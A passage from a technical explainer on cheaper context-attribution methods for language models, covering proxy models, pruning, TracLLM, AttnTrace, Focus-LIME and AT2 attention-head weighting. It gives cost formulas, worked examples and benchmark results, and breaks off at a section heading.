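| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

After four prompts, the mean of d is 0.065, s is 0.030 and t is 5.84, so the interval runs from −0.023 to 0.153. It includes zero, so the test continues. The fifth prompt raises the mean to 0.070 and lowers s to 0.028, while t falls to 4.60. The interval now runs from 0.012 to 0.128, which excludes zero, so the proxy passes.

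The choice of proxy can make a large difference. When the task was to label sentences as positive or negative, LIME explanations from Qwen 2.5 7B predicted GPT-4o's labels 89% of the time. Those from Qwen 2.5 0.5B did so only 26% of the time, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The 99% figure is somewhat too high because it applies to an interval computed once. This test computes an interval after every prompt and stops as soon as zero falls outside it, so there are several chances for a bad proxy to pass by luck. Trying several proxies adds more chances. The researchers compared the test's decisions with each proxy's fidelity over the whole dataset and found an average precision of 98.9%, meaning that almost every proxy that passed did meet the threshold. The few that passed wrongly still reached more than 89% of the target's fidelity on average, so they only just missed it.

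Recall, the share of adequate proxies that pass, was 96% to 97% with Kernel SHAP but only 76% to 80% with LIME. Low recall is less of a problem than low precision, because the test can store the target's outputs and reuse them for every candidate, so trying another small model requires few extra queries to the target. For each expensive model in the study, at least one cheap model passed.

### The input-level check and the fallback

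Passing the first test only shows that a proxy is good enough on average, so screen-and-apply also checks, for each new prompt, whether the proxy and the target give the same answer. If they do, the user takes the proxy's explanation; otherwise, the user runs the full set of queries on the target. An explanation is about a particular answer, so it would make little sense to explain the target's "1931" with a proxy that output "1804". The comparison is simple with fixed labels, but with free text someone has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

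This check makes a clear difference on high school chemistry, an MMLU subject. LIME explanations from Qwen 7B predicted GPT-4o's answers 59% of the time across all questions and 73% of the time on questions where the two models agreed.

Even then, a proxy may not be faithful enough. With Qwen 32B as the target, the same proxy's explanations reached 77% on the chemistry questions where the models agreed, while Qwen 32B's own explanations reached 89% over all the chemistry questions. That is about 87% of the target's fidelity, just under the 90% threshold. A proxy could pass on a mixture of subjects and still be too weak on one of them, so the sample for the task-level check should resemble the prompts the user wants to explain.

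### How much money the method saves

The study covered 12 models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 and two of Llama 3.1. Its three main tasks were labeling the sentiment of sentences, answering MMLU questions, and writing short answers to search queries from a dataset called Natural Questions. The researchers report savings as a cost reduction ratio, the cost of explaining every prompt on the target divided by the cost of screen-and-apply. Suppose the models agree on a share a of the prompts, the proxy costs r times as much as the target per explanation, and the task-level check costs a share c of the full bill. Then

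cost reduction ratio = 1 / (a × r + (1 − a) + c)

If the models agree on 90% of prompts, the proxy costs 3% as much as the target, and screening costs 2% of the target-only bill, then using only the target costs 1 / (0.027 + 0.10 + 0.02) = 6.8 times as much as using the proxy with fallback. A free proxy would raise this ratio only to 8.3, because most of the remaining cost comes from running the target on the other 10% of prompts. Once a proxy is this cheap, finding one that agrees with the target more often saves more than finding a cheaper one.

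For GPT-4o the ratios were as follows:

| Task | Prompts | LIME, average proxy, paid access | LIME, best proxy, paid access | LIME, best proxy, run locally | Kernel SHAP, best proxy, run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2,210 | 8.74 | 10.33 | 14.17 | 14.17 |
| MMLU | 1,321 | 3.41 | 4.84 | 5.62 | 5.62 |
| Natural Questions | 200 | 5.70 | 7.41 | 10.53 | 11.11 |

With LIME and the best local proxy, these ratios correspond to savings of 93%, 82% and 91%. Their average is close to the paper's headline figure of 88.2%, but that figure is not a reasonable estimate for a task like MMLU.

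The local figures appear to count the proxy's computation as free. The Natural Questions ratio of 10.53 is 200 divided by 19, so screening and fallback together cost as much as explaining 19 of the 200 answers on GPT-4o. The task-level check must have stopped early, because using all 50 prompts would have cost a quarter as much as explaining all 200 answers, and the ratio could not have exceeded 4.

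Savings are smaller when the target is already cheap. For GPT-4o mini, the average LIME ratios with paid proxies were 2.50 on sentiment, 1.83 on MMLU and 3.65 on Natural Questions. In the study's price list, GPT-4o mini costs $0.15 per million input tokens and Qwen 7B costs $0.07, so switching to the proxy only about halves the price.

All these ratios are relative to explanations that take 1,000 queries each. LOO scores for a typical HotpotQA prompt take only 42 queries. Screen-and-apply could still save a similar percentage of queries on LOO scores, but from a total more than twenty times smaller.

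### Using the explanations to edit prompts

Two further experiments are closer to context attribution because the sources are worked examples, placed in the prompt before a question to show the model what to do. In one, the researchers ranked the examples with Kernel SHAP and removed the least important ones for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. Across eight sets of questions, they could remove an average of 55% of the examples using explanations from Qwen proxies, compared with 60% using GPT-4o's own explanations.

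That percentage looks less impressive next to the random baseline. Deleting examples at random removed 46% of them before performance fell too far, which is 76% of what GPT-4o's explanations achieved. The proxies delivered about two-thirds of GPT-4o's improvement over random deletion (9.5 of 14.6 percentage points). They still beat two specialized compression methods, LLMLingua and AttnComp, which removed 50% and 51%.

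The proxies did better at finding harmful examples. The researchers added poisoned examples until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative score. On the sentiment task, accuracy recovered to 94.0% with proxy explanations and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own, against 87.1% after random deletion. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy was 90.7%, 91.5% and 79.6% respectively. Finding harmful examples is probably easier for a proxy because only the sign of each score has to be right, while compression depends on correctly ranking many examples that each help a little.

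### Fidelity does not require matching scores

A proxy can pass the task-level check even if its scores differ from the target's, because fidelity only measures how well an explanation predicts answers. For example, two explanations of the bridge answer might both give sentence 2 a weight of 4 and every other sentence zero, except that one gives sentence 1 a weight of 1.5. Both predict "1931" when the weights of the remaining sentences add up to more than 2, which happens only when sentence 2 remains. Their predictions match for every possible deletion, so their fidelity is identical even though only one of them counts sentence 1 as mattering.

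An explanation can have high fidelity even when its scores are nearly worthless. On the sentiment task, Qwen 0.5B's LIME explanations predicted the model's own labels 98.8% of the time, as would be expected if the model gave almost every altered sentence the same label, since the explanations would only have to predict that label each time. The results for other targets also suggest this. For example, Qwen 0.5B's LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations predicted GPT-4o's labels with almost the same accuracy, 26.38% and 26.42%, as they would if both always predicted the same label.

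Comparing a proxy with the target's own explanations can also be too easy a test. With Kernel SHAP, Qwen 1.5B's explanations of itself predicted its sentiment labels 60% of the time, while those built from Llama 70B did so 76% of the time. Llama 70B would easily pass as a proxy, but probably because Qwen 1.5B's own explanations were poor rather than because the two models rely on the same words.

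### Equal answers, different reasons

The input-level check assumes that models which give the same answer probably have similar reasons for it. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how closely agreement on answers goes with agreement on LOO scores. They used 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families and 3,270 true-or-false questions from BoolQ, each with a short passage. For each model, they recorded the log-odds of "true" against "false" and used them to compute each sentence's LOO score. They compared models by squared correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none.

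For the median pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.718 between their log-odds and 0.451 between their leave-one-out (LOO) scores. For comparison, squaring AttriBoT's correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 gives 0.88 and 0.77. When the sources were single words instead of sentences, the squared correlation between LOO scores fell to 0.168. Measurement noise explains little of the disagreement between sentence scores, since repeated measurements agreed at 0.913 or better.

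However, the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 exaggerates the problem. Any two competent models give high log-odds when the right answer is "true" and low ones when it is "false", which alone produces a strong correlation. Among questions whose right answer is "true", agreement was 0.498 on log-odds and 0.428 on LOO scores. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions that both models answered correctly, agreement on LOO scores rose to 0.559 where the answer was "true" and 0.508 where it was "false". This gives some support to the input-level check, since models agree more about the sentences when they agree on the right answer. But a proxy's scores still leave nearly half of the variation in the target's scores unexplained.

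It may be more useful to check, on each prompt, whether one sentence stands out in the proxy's scores. Using Qwen 2.5 14B as a proxy for GPT-4o, Chlenski and colleagues sorted prompts by how strongly a single sentence supported the answer. In the top third, Qwen picked out GPT-4o's most influential sentence in the passage 82% of the time, compared with 29% for random choice and 63% for choosing by word overlap. In the rest, Qwen did so 47% of the time. The pattern also held for other closed targets and with Llama 3.1 8B as the proxy. Selecting prompts on which the proxy was confident did not help for any of the 12 pairs tested. A standout sentence therefore gives a user more reason to trust the top of the ranking than a confident answer does.

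Difficult reasoning may weaken both checks in screen-and-apply. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* acknowledges that small and large models may diverge on problems such as complex symbolic logic, and treats the fallback as the safeguard, though using it reduces the savings. But the fallback only applies when the answers differ. If a small model guesses the right option on a multiple-choice question that the target worked out from the text, the input-level check will accept the small model's explanation. The task-level check could detect this only if it happened often enough to lower average fidelity.

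Chlenski and colleagues recommend validating a proxy on the same kind of explanation the user wants. For LOO scores, the user computes them on the target for a sample of prompts and compares them with the proxy's. For 50 prompts the size of HotpotQA's, this takes 2,100 queries to the target, far fewer than the 50,000 needed for the same number of LIME explanations. But LOO scores require log-probabilities, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, whose interfaces don't provide them. For the Natural Questions experiment, the screen-and-apply researchers instead measured how similar the text of each new answer was to the original. That works with any model that returns text, but it misses deletions that make an answer less probable without changing its wording.

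## Discarding most of the prompt before the expensive step

A proxy does not have to supply the final scores. Its ranking can instead pick out the few sources worth testing on the target. In most question-answering prompts only a handful of sources affect the response, so exact LOO spends nearly all its runs confirming that the others don't matter. Several methods try to avoid those runs by working in two stages:

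1. A cheap pass ranks all the sources, or groups of them.
2. The method discards the low-ranked ones, usually most of the prompt.
3. The target runs ablations on the sources that remain.

The methods differ in what they use for the low-compute first pass and whether the discarded text stays in the prompt while the target model scores the remaining text.

### Paragraphs first, then sentences

AttriBoT's hierarchical scoring needs no second model. Liu and colleagues use the target for both stages, but start with larger pieces of text:

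1. Delete each paragraph in turn from the full prompt and record the fall in the response's log-probability.
2. Keep the paragraphs with the largest falls, for example two out of ten.
3. Join the kept paragraphs into a shortened context.
4. Compute an LOO score for each sentence in the shortened context.

Suppose every paragraph has H sentences and the method keeps a fraction β of the paragraphs. Step 1 takes |C|/H runs, each over |C| − H sentences. Step 4 takes β|C| runs, each over β|C| − 1 sentences. The total is

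cost = 2PT × [(|C|/H)(|C| − H) + β|C|(β|C| − 1)]

Compute is easier to count in readings, where one reading is the target processing one source, which takes 2PT operations. For 50 sentences in ten paragraphs of five, about the size of a SQuAD prompt, exact LOO takes 50 × 49 = 2,450 readings. Hierarchical scoring that keeps two paragraphs takes 10 × 45 = 450 readings for the paragraphs and 10 × 9 = 90 for the ten remaining sentences. The total is 540 readings, a speed-up of about 4.5.

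If the number of kept paragraphs stays fixed while the prompt grows, the speed-up approaches H. The research papers in QASPER have about three paragraphs per section, so scoring sections first can make attribution at most about three times faster. Larger groups raise this limit but leave more sentences for the second stage. In the 50-sentence prompt, keeping two groups of ten would take 200 + 380 = 580 readings, slightly more than with groups of five.

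The method assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For Llama 70B on HotpotQA, the Pearson correlation between the two was 0.97. That is high, but a few large values can dominate a Pearson correlation. Even when a paragraph's score matches the sum, the method can discard important sentences. If one sentence has an LOO score of 2.0 and another in the same paragraph has −1.9, deleting the paragraph may change almost nothing, and the method will then discard both.

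Other departures from the sum are harmless. In the earlier example about the birthplace of a bridge's engineer, the response needed two sentences, and each had an LOO score of 4.0. If both were in one paragraph, their scores would sum to 8.0, but deleting the paragraph would lower the log-probability by only 4.0, which is still more than enough for the paragraph to be kept.

### Ranking with a proxy and rescoring with the target

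AttriBoT's proxy pruning ranks individual sources instead of groups:

1. Compute an LOO score for every source on the proxy, using the target's response.
2. Keep the highest-scoring fraction α.
3. Build a shortened context from the kept sources.
4. Compute their LOO scores on the target.

With P′ parameters in the proxy and P in the target, the total is

cost = 2P′T|C|(|C| − 1) + 2PTα|C|(α|C| − 1)

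For 50 sources with 20% kept, the 70B target again makes 90 readings. An 8B proxy makes 2,450, each taking 8/70 as much compute as a target reading, so together they add the equivalent of 280 target readings. The total is 370, a speed-up of 6.6. A 1B proxy adds the equivalent of only 35, for a total of 125 and a speed-up of about 20.

With the 1B proxy, the target accounts for almost three-quarters of the computation, so keeping fewer sources reduces the total more than using a smaller proxy. Keeping five sources instead of ten cuts the target's readings from 90 to 20 and raises the speed-up to about 45 times. Liu and colleagues advise keeping three to five sentences or paragraphs when only a small part of the context is relevant.

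For long prompts with a fixed number of survivors, the speed-up approaches P/P′, the same as for a proxy alone. (The last line of the derivation in the paper's appendix misprints this limit as P.) With a fixed fraction α of survivors, the target's computation also grows with the square of the prompt length, and the limit is 1/(α² + P′/P). If α is 0.2, the limit is about 6.5 for the 8B proxy and 18 for the 1B one.

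Proxy pruning always takes more compute than using the proxy's scores directly, but it lets the target model itself score the sources that seem to matter most, provided the proxy has kept them. On HotpotQA, where prompts have about 41 sentences, the ten sentences that Llama 8B scored highest included 85% of Llama 70B's outlier sources. For proxies in general, Liu and colleagues give a recall of 90% when half the sources remain.

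With a recall of 85%, mAP can't rise much above 0.85 even if the target orders the survivors perfectly, because an outlier that the proxy has discarded adds little or nothing to average precision. This loss is relative to exact LOO. Pruning loses little compared with a proxy-only ranking, which would also have put those outliers below tenth place.

Both kinds of pruning can be combined with caching, and the proxy can also handle the paragraph stage. Liu and colleagues found that hierarchical scoring was most accurate when the target model did all the scoring, and that using a proxy made it faster but less faithful.

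### Narrowing the search in several rounds

A longer prompt may justify more than one round of discarding. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, built a tracing tool that returns the K texts that contributed most to a response, where the user chooses K. For 200 passages and K = 5, it works like this:

1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than five groups. This gives eight groups of 25 passages.
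2. Score each group and keep the best five, which hold 125 passages.
3. Halve each kept group, giving ten groups of 12 or 13.
4. Score the new groups in a prompt that contains only the kept text. Keep five, halve them, and continue until every group is a single passage.

The search takes six rounds and computes at most 58 group scores. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of passages, so doubling the number of passages adds one round.

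With K = 1, the procedure is a binary search. Wang, Zou and colleagues tried it on a well-known mistake by Google's AI Overviews, which had recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. The advice came from a joke on Reddit, and TracLLM identified that joke among all 303 comments in the thread. A search of that size needs at most nine rounds, with two groups in each.

Any attribution method can score the groups. By default, TracLLM combines three scores: the probability of the response when only that group is in the prompt, the group's LOO score, and an estimate of its Shapley value. To estimate Shapley values, it adds the groups to an empty prompt in 20 random orders and records how much each addition raises the probability of the response. It then doubles the LOO score and takes the highest of the three scores for each text.

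TracLLM also changes the Shapley estimate by averaging only the largest fifth of a group's recorded rises. Suppose the response is "Alice is taller than Charlie", and the evidence is one passage saying Alice is taller than Bob and another saying Bob is taller than Charlie. Adding either passage helps only when the other is already there, so an average over all orders understates both. Keeping only the largest rises corrects for this, but the result is no longer a Shapley value, and it favors groups whose measurements happen to vary a lot.

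Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that the search keeps every relevant text under two idealized conditions. First, there must be a set of at most K relevant texts such that the model gives the response exactly when all of them are present, or exactly when at least one is. Second, the group scores must be exact Shapley values, computed from whether the model gives that response. A group's value is then positive if it contains a relevant text and zero otherwise. At most K groups can have positive values, so the search keeps them all.

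The proof does not cover mixed cases. Suppose the model gives the response if passages A and B are both present, or if C is present. If B and C are in the same group, that group is sufficient by itself, so A's group has a value of zero and the search may discard it.

### Attention as the cheap pass

TracLLM still runs the model many times. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, rank the texts by attention weights instead, which the model computes anyway while reading the prompt. Their method gives every attention head the same weight, with no training to find out which heads are informative:

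1. Draw a random 40% of the texts and put them in a prompt with the question and the original response.
2. For each token in those texts, average the attention that the response's tokens pay to it, over all heads and layers.
3. Score each text by the average of its five highest tokens.
4. Repeat for 30 random draws, add up each text's scores and divide by 30.

Using five tokens helps because models concentrate much of their attention on a few tokens, such as the period at the end of a sentence, and the weights on the other tokens are mostly noise. Averaging over a whole passage would dilute the useful weights with that noise.

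The random draws reduce competition between texts for attention. Attention weights add up to one, so if m tokens have identical keys, each can get at most 1/m. Wang, Geng and colleagues prove a looser bound for tokens with similar keys. They also found that, with the prompt length fixed, the highest attention weight on any of the texts that led to the same answer fell as they added more such texts. If five texts in a prompt would each produce the response, a 40% sample contains two of them on average, so each gets a larger share of the attention.

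The final step also adds some noise, because it divides each text's total by 30 regardless of how many of the 30 draws included that text. A text appears in 12 draws on average, so one that appeared in 15 would score 25% higher than one that appeared in 12, given the same attention in each draw.

AttnTrace stops after the ranking, which takes little compute, and runs no ablations on the target model. In one experiment, Wang, Geng and colleagues added a different second stage, passing the top three texts to a separate program that detects planted instructions. Given whole prompts, that program flagged every one, including the harmless ones. Given only the top three texts, it flagged 6% of the harmless prompts but missed up to 21% of the prompts that contained planted instructions. A user could instead ablate the top texts on the target model.

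### How well the tracing tools find known texts

Both teams tested their tools by inserting texts that led the model to a particular answer, then using each method to pick the five most influential texts. In the table, precision is the share of those five that the researchers had inserted. The MuSiQue prompts are about 11,000 words long, split into 100-word passages, and the HotpotQA prompts contain 50 retrieved texts. The model is Llama 3.1 8B throughout.

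| Method | MuSiQue precision | MuSiQue seconds | HotpotQA precision | HotpotQA seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 0.17 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| Shapley, 20 random orders | 0.95 | 1,876 | 0.78 | 282 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
| Each text alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Plain average attention | 0.77 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

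TracLLM is about as accurate as the Shapley estimate and takes between a fifth and a half of the time. Its speed advantage grows with length. On stories averaging 18,000 words, TracLLM took 645 seconds and the Shapley estimate took 4,280. AttnTrace is more accurate than TracLLM on both datasets in the table and at least 16 times faster.

The "each text alone" method puts one text at a time in the prompt and measures the probability of the response. It matches TracLLM on MuSiQue in a hundredth of the time, which makes TracLLM's result less impressive. It works there because each inserted text was usually enough to produce the answer. When the answer depended on two texts together, it found only 14% of them in one test and 36% in another, while TracLLM found 95% and 91%, and AttnTrace later found 98% and 99%. When the researchers inserted just one text, its recall was 84% and 78% in two sets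 of tests, against 93% and 92% for TracLLM. TracLLM's extra running time is therefore worthwhile mainly when texts work in combination or when only a few are responsible. For texts that work in combination, AttnTrace does as well in much less time.

LOO does badly here because the prompts contain several texts that lead to the same answer, so deleting one changes little. The table shows how well each method recovers texts known to be responsible, not how closely TracLLM or AttnTrace would reproduce the target's LOO scores, which is what AttriBoT's mAP measures.

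TracLLM's tests on harmless material gave more varied results. When the researchers hid a statement in a 10,000-word context, TracLLM found 96% of the passages that contained it, and deleting the five texts it returned reduced the model's accuracy from 76% to zero. With ordinary questions from Natural Questions, its top-ranked text supported the answer in 77% of cases, according to GPT-4o mini. The other 23% may include both mistakes by TracLLM and texts that influenced the answer without supporting it.

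AttnTrace also works when one model's attention is used to trace another model's answers. On MuSiQue, Llama 8B's attention found 92% of the inserted passages when GPT-5 wrote the answers, compared with 93% when Llama 8B wrote them. The figure could be lower for ordinary documents, because any model can easily connect an answer to an inserted text that dictates it.

*Learning What Matters* (Allchin, 2026) gives a reason for caution about using attention to decide what to discard. On retrieval tasks with known evidence, Allchin hid parts of the context and checked whether the answer changed. Models attended to outdated facts that did not affect their answers. He then trained a small selector to choose which blocks of context to keep. On a multi-step reasoning task, the selector's accuracy varied from 36% to 98% between training runs when it learned from a large model's attention, but was at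 least 99% in every run when it learned from the results of hiding context.

Attention to an irrelevant fact does limited harm if ablations on the target model follow, because that fact will score near zero. It does more harm when irrelevant facts displace evidence that the answer needed.

### Keeping the discarded text in the prompt

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Focus-LIME*, come from the team that developed screen-and-apply. They wanted scores for single words in long documents, where LIME breaks down. A 6,000-word contract has six times as many words as LIME has random deletions if it uses 1,000 of them, so the fitted weights are mostly noise. Focus-LIME uses a proxy to reduce the number of words that need weights:

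1. Split the document into paragraphs, run LIME on the proxy and keep the highest-scoring paragraphs.
2. Split those into smaller pieces and repeat until the remaining text is short enough.
3. Run LIME on the target. Each word in the remaining text has a 50% chance of deletion, and everything outside it stays in place.
4. Fit the linear model using only the words that could be deleted.

If the proxy narrows the contract to 100 words, the target has ten random deletions per word instead of one for every six words. The rest of the contract stays in the prompt, so the target still processes nearly all of it on every run. Focus-LIME therefore saves computation only by needing fewer runs. Liu, Yu and colleagues report no running times, so the size of the saving is unclear.

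Accuracy was measured by deleting the highest-scoring words and recording how far the probability of the target model's yes-or-no answer fell, averaged over deletions of 1 to 100 words. With a proxy narrowing the document, the average fall for GPT-4o was 0.481 on legal contracts and 0.287 on research papers. When GPT-4o narrowed the document itself, the falls were 0.489 and 0.291, so using the proxy reduced accuracy very little. The results for DeepSeek V3 were similarly close.

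Two other baselines scored zero on everything. One ran LIME on the target over the whole document with 1,000 deletions, and the other ran it on the proxy with 10,000. Word-level LIME fails on documents of this length, so these baselines were easy to beat. Scoring sentences first would have been a stronger baseline.

The words Focus-LIME selects also overlap with the evidence that lawyers had marked in the contracts. It covered 65% of the lawyers' words when it returned one and a half times as many words as they had marked, and 91% when it returned twice as many.

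Narrowing seems to help with short texts too. On film reviews averaging 228 words, the researchers fixed the least important words in place one by one and refitted LIME each time. The best stage improved on ordinary LIME by 11.4% on average. But they chose that stage using the same measure, so some improvement would have appeared by chance.

### Lost sources and changed scores

All these methods can lose a source that matters, because a discarded source cannot return later in the same search. The risk grows with the number of rounds. If each of TracLLM's six rounds had an independent 98% chance of keeping a relevant passage, the passage would survive all six only 89% of the time.

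One remedy is to search again. The user can delete the five texts TracLLM returns and check whether the model still gives the same response. If it does, either something else in the prompt is enough to produce it or the model already knew the answer, and the user can search the remaining text. In a test with ten inserted texts, this took 2.11 searches on average and found 80% of the passages containing them.

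Even the sources that survive can get different scores, because AttriBoT and TracLLM measure them in a shortened prompt. If K is the set of kept sources, the target's final score for source i is

log p(response | query, K) − log p(response | query, K without source i)

This is an LOO score, but for a different prompt. Suppose pruning reduces the Harlow Bridge context to sentences 1 and 2, and the probability of "1931" is then 0.88. With made-up probabilities of 0.005 for sentence 1 alone and 0.66 for sentence 2 alone, the scores are:

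| Sentence | LOO score in the full prompt | LOO score in the shortened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 5.17 |

The order is the same but both scores have risen, even though the discarded sentences had LOO scores of about zero.

The change is much worse if pruning separates two sources that the response needs together. In the example about the engineer's birthplace, each sentence has a score of 4.0 in the full prompt. If the pruning pass discards one, the response is already improbable, so deleting the other changes nothing and its score falls to zero. A single pruning mistake therefore hides both pieces of evidence. Discarding one of two copies of the same fact instead raises the score of the remaining copy.

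Models behave differently when most of the context is removed. On HotpotQA, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a model answered substantially better when it had only the two relevant passages than when it had the whole context. Pruning the context by attribution scores also improved its answers. Attributions measured on the shortened prompt may therefore not reflect how the model used the full one.

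With one extra run, the user can detect part of the problem by comparing the log-probability of the response in the shortened prompt with its value in the full prompt. A large difference means that the discarded sources mattered jointly, but a small difference does not guarantee that the scores of the remaining sources are unchanged. In the bridge example, the difference is only 0.02, yet the score of sentence 2 changes by 0.67, because that score also depends on how the model behaves when the sentence is missing.

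The more thorough solution is to do as Focus-LIME does and leave the discarded text in place. Each survivor then gets its exact LOO score, and the only remaining error is the loss of sources. For 50 sources with ten survivors, the target needs 10 × 49 = 490 readings for this instead of 90:

| Cheap pass | Cost of cheap pass, in target readings | Speed-up, shortened prompt | Speed-up, full prompt |
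|---|---|---|---|
| Target, groups of five | 450 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 8B proxy | 280 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| 1B proxy | 35 | 19.6 | 4.7 |

Even if the proxy's pass took no compute, the speed-up with the full prompt would be only fivefold, because the target still tests a fifth of the sources at full length. Most of the advantage of a very small proxy therefore depends on shortening the prompt.

AttriBoT's accuracy tests compare its final rankings with exact LOO in the full prompt, so they measure both errors together. Rescoring the retained sources in the full prompt on a small sample would separate the two. If the ranking barely changes, the shortened prompt is adequate for that kind of material, and any remaining disagreement with exact LOO comes from sources that the first pass discarded.

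## Predicting ablation effects from attention weights

AttnTrace uses little compute because it ranks texts by attention averaged over every head, but researchers have long disagreed about whether attention weights show what a model relied on.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights mostly don't explain a model's predictions. Across a range of language tasks, the weights often had no correlation with gradient-based importance scores, and very different attention patterns could lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They found that the alternative attention patterns did poorly on a simple diagnostic test, so their existence doesn't prove that the original weights are uninformative.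 Their experiments used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer.

Context attribution narrows the dispute to whether attention weights predict what happens when a source is removed, which experiments can test. How well averaged attention predicts this depends on the model. In the ContextCite experiments, averaged attention was nearly as accurate as the per-example surrogate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. Liu and colleagues likewise found that it matched LOO scores better on Qwen than on Llama.

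In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem is averaging attention across heads. They gave Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini a report of an American football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards, then added in a second sentence that he had made three, from 27, 21 and 25 yards. While it wrote that second sentence, one head in layer 19 attended to exactly those three numbers in the report. Heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to parts that seem unrelated to the question. An average counts all three heads equally, and in this example the highest average score went to a seemingly arbitrary token.

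### One coefficient per head

Attribution with Attention (AT2) gives each attention head a coefficient that determines how much the method relies on it. AT2 learns these coefficients once for each target model, from ablations of many prompts, and then scores new prompts without ablating them.

Let a_h(i, j) be the weight that head h gives to prompt token i while the model produces response token j. For a response Y with |Y| tokens, the head's attention to source s is

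A_h(s) = (1 / |Y|) × sum of a_h(i, j) over all tokens i in s and all tokens j in Y

and the source's score is

score(s) = θ_1 A_1(s) + θ_2 A_2(s) + … + θ_N A_N(s)

where θ_h is the coefficient of head h and N is the number of heads in the whole model. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so N is 1,024. Averaged attention is the special case in which every coefficient is the same.

Take a model with three heads and two of the sentences about the Harlow Bridge, sentence 2 (the 1931 opening) and sentence 3 (the ferry of 1804). Suppose "1931" consists of two tokens, and that head 1 gives the tokens of sentence 2 a total weight of 0.50 for the first and 0.70 for the second. Then A_1 is 0.60 for that sentence. With invented values for the rest:

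| | Coefficient | Attention to sentence 2 | Attention to sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 5.0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Head 2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Head 3 | −0.4 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Plain average | | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| AT2 score | | 3.00 | 0.42 |

The plain average puts the ferry first. AT2 puts the opening date far ahead, because it relies almost entirely on head 1.

The formula adds up attention over a source's tokens, so a sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues can therefore train AT2 on single tokens and use the same coefficients to score sentences or whole passages.

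### Training on masked prompts

The coefficients come from the following procedure:

1. Take 2,000 prompts and have the target model answer each one.
2. For each prompt, draw 32 random ablations. Each token of the context has a 50% chance of being hidden.
3. Compute the probability of each sentence of the original response under every ablation, and convert it to log-odds (the logit transformation).
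4. Predict the effect of each ablation by adding up the current scores of the tokens that remain.
5. Compute the Pearson correlation between the 32 predictions and the 32 log-odds, and adjust the coefficients to raise it on average over the prompts. In machine-learning terms, the loss is the negative of this correlation.

The coefficients start out equal, so training begins from averaged attention. Training then runs for 1,000 steps, each using 512 prompts and one randomly chosen response sentence from each prompt. These steps take little compute because they only reweight stored numbers, so nearly all the compute goes to the 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 forward passes that measure the ablations.

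To hide a token, the researchers set the attention it receives to zero in every layer and head.

The bridge example shows what the loss rewards. Here are the four possible ablations of sentences 2 and 3, with the same invented probabilities as before:

| Sentences kept | Probability of "1931" | Log-odds | Prediction, plain average | Prediction, AT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.60 | 3.42 |
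| 2 only | 0.92 | 2.44 | 0.25 | 3.00 |
| 3 only | 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Neither | 0.006 | −5.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The plain average's predictions have a correlation of 0.60 with the log-odds, compared with 0.99 for AT2's. Training adjusts the coefficients, which moves the predictions from the plain average's toward AT2's.

A correlation doesn't depend on the level or scale of the predictions. This helps when a single set of coefficients is used for thousands of prompts, because some responses stay likely whatever the ablation removes and others are unlikely from the start. But it also means that AT2 scores have no fixed unit. Sentence 2's score of 3.00 does not mean that hiding it lowers the log-probability by 3, and a score of 3.00 in another prompt may correspond to a much larger or smaller effect. The scores can rank the sources within one prompt, but a user can't apply a single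 cut-off to many prompts without further calibration.

### How many attributions repay the training

A per-example surrogate with 32 ablations needs 32 forward passes for every prompt. AT2's training therefore pays for itself after 64,000 / 32 = 2,000 prompts. Against a surrogate with 256 ablations, the break-even point is 250 prompts. The same division gives break-even points for the other methods described so far, using the typical HotpotQA prompt with 41 sentences and 1,249 tokens:

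| Alternative to AT2 | Target-model passes per prompt | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, 32 ablations | 32 | 2,000 prompts |
| Surrogate, 256 ablations | 256 | 250 prompts |
| Exact LOO on sentences | 42 | about 1,500 prompts |
| Exact LOO on tokens | 1,250 | about 50 prompts |
| LOO on sentences, proxy one-eighth the size | 5.25 | about 12,000 prompts |

These figures leave out the compute that AT2 uses on each new prompt, which is less than half a forward pass. Including it noticeably changes only the last row, which rises to as much as 13,500. The figures also assume that every pass takes the same compute. A surrogate that deletes text instead of masking it processes only half the context on average, which doubles its break-even points to 4,000 and 500. But the training prompts may be much shorter than the prompts a user wants to explain. If they are a tenth of the length,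 training takes about a tenth as much compute relative to the alternatives, and every break-even point falls accordingly.

Users of a few popular models, including Phi-4-mini, can skip the training because AT2's developers provide trained coefficients, according to the Python package's page on PyPI. Any other model needs its own 64,000 passes, since the coefficients belong to particular attention heads. Their pattern also varies between models: the large coefficients cluster in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but are spread more evenly across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

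### Results on three models

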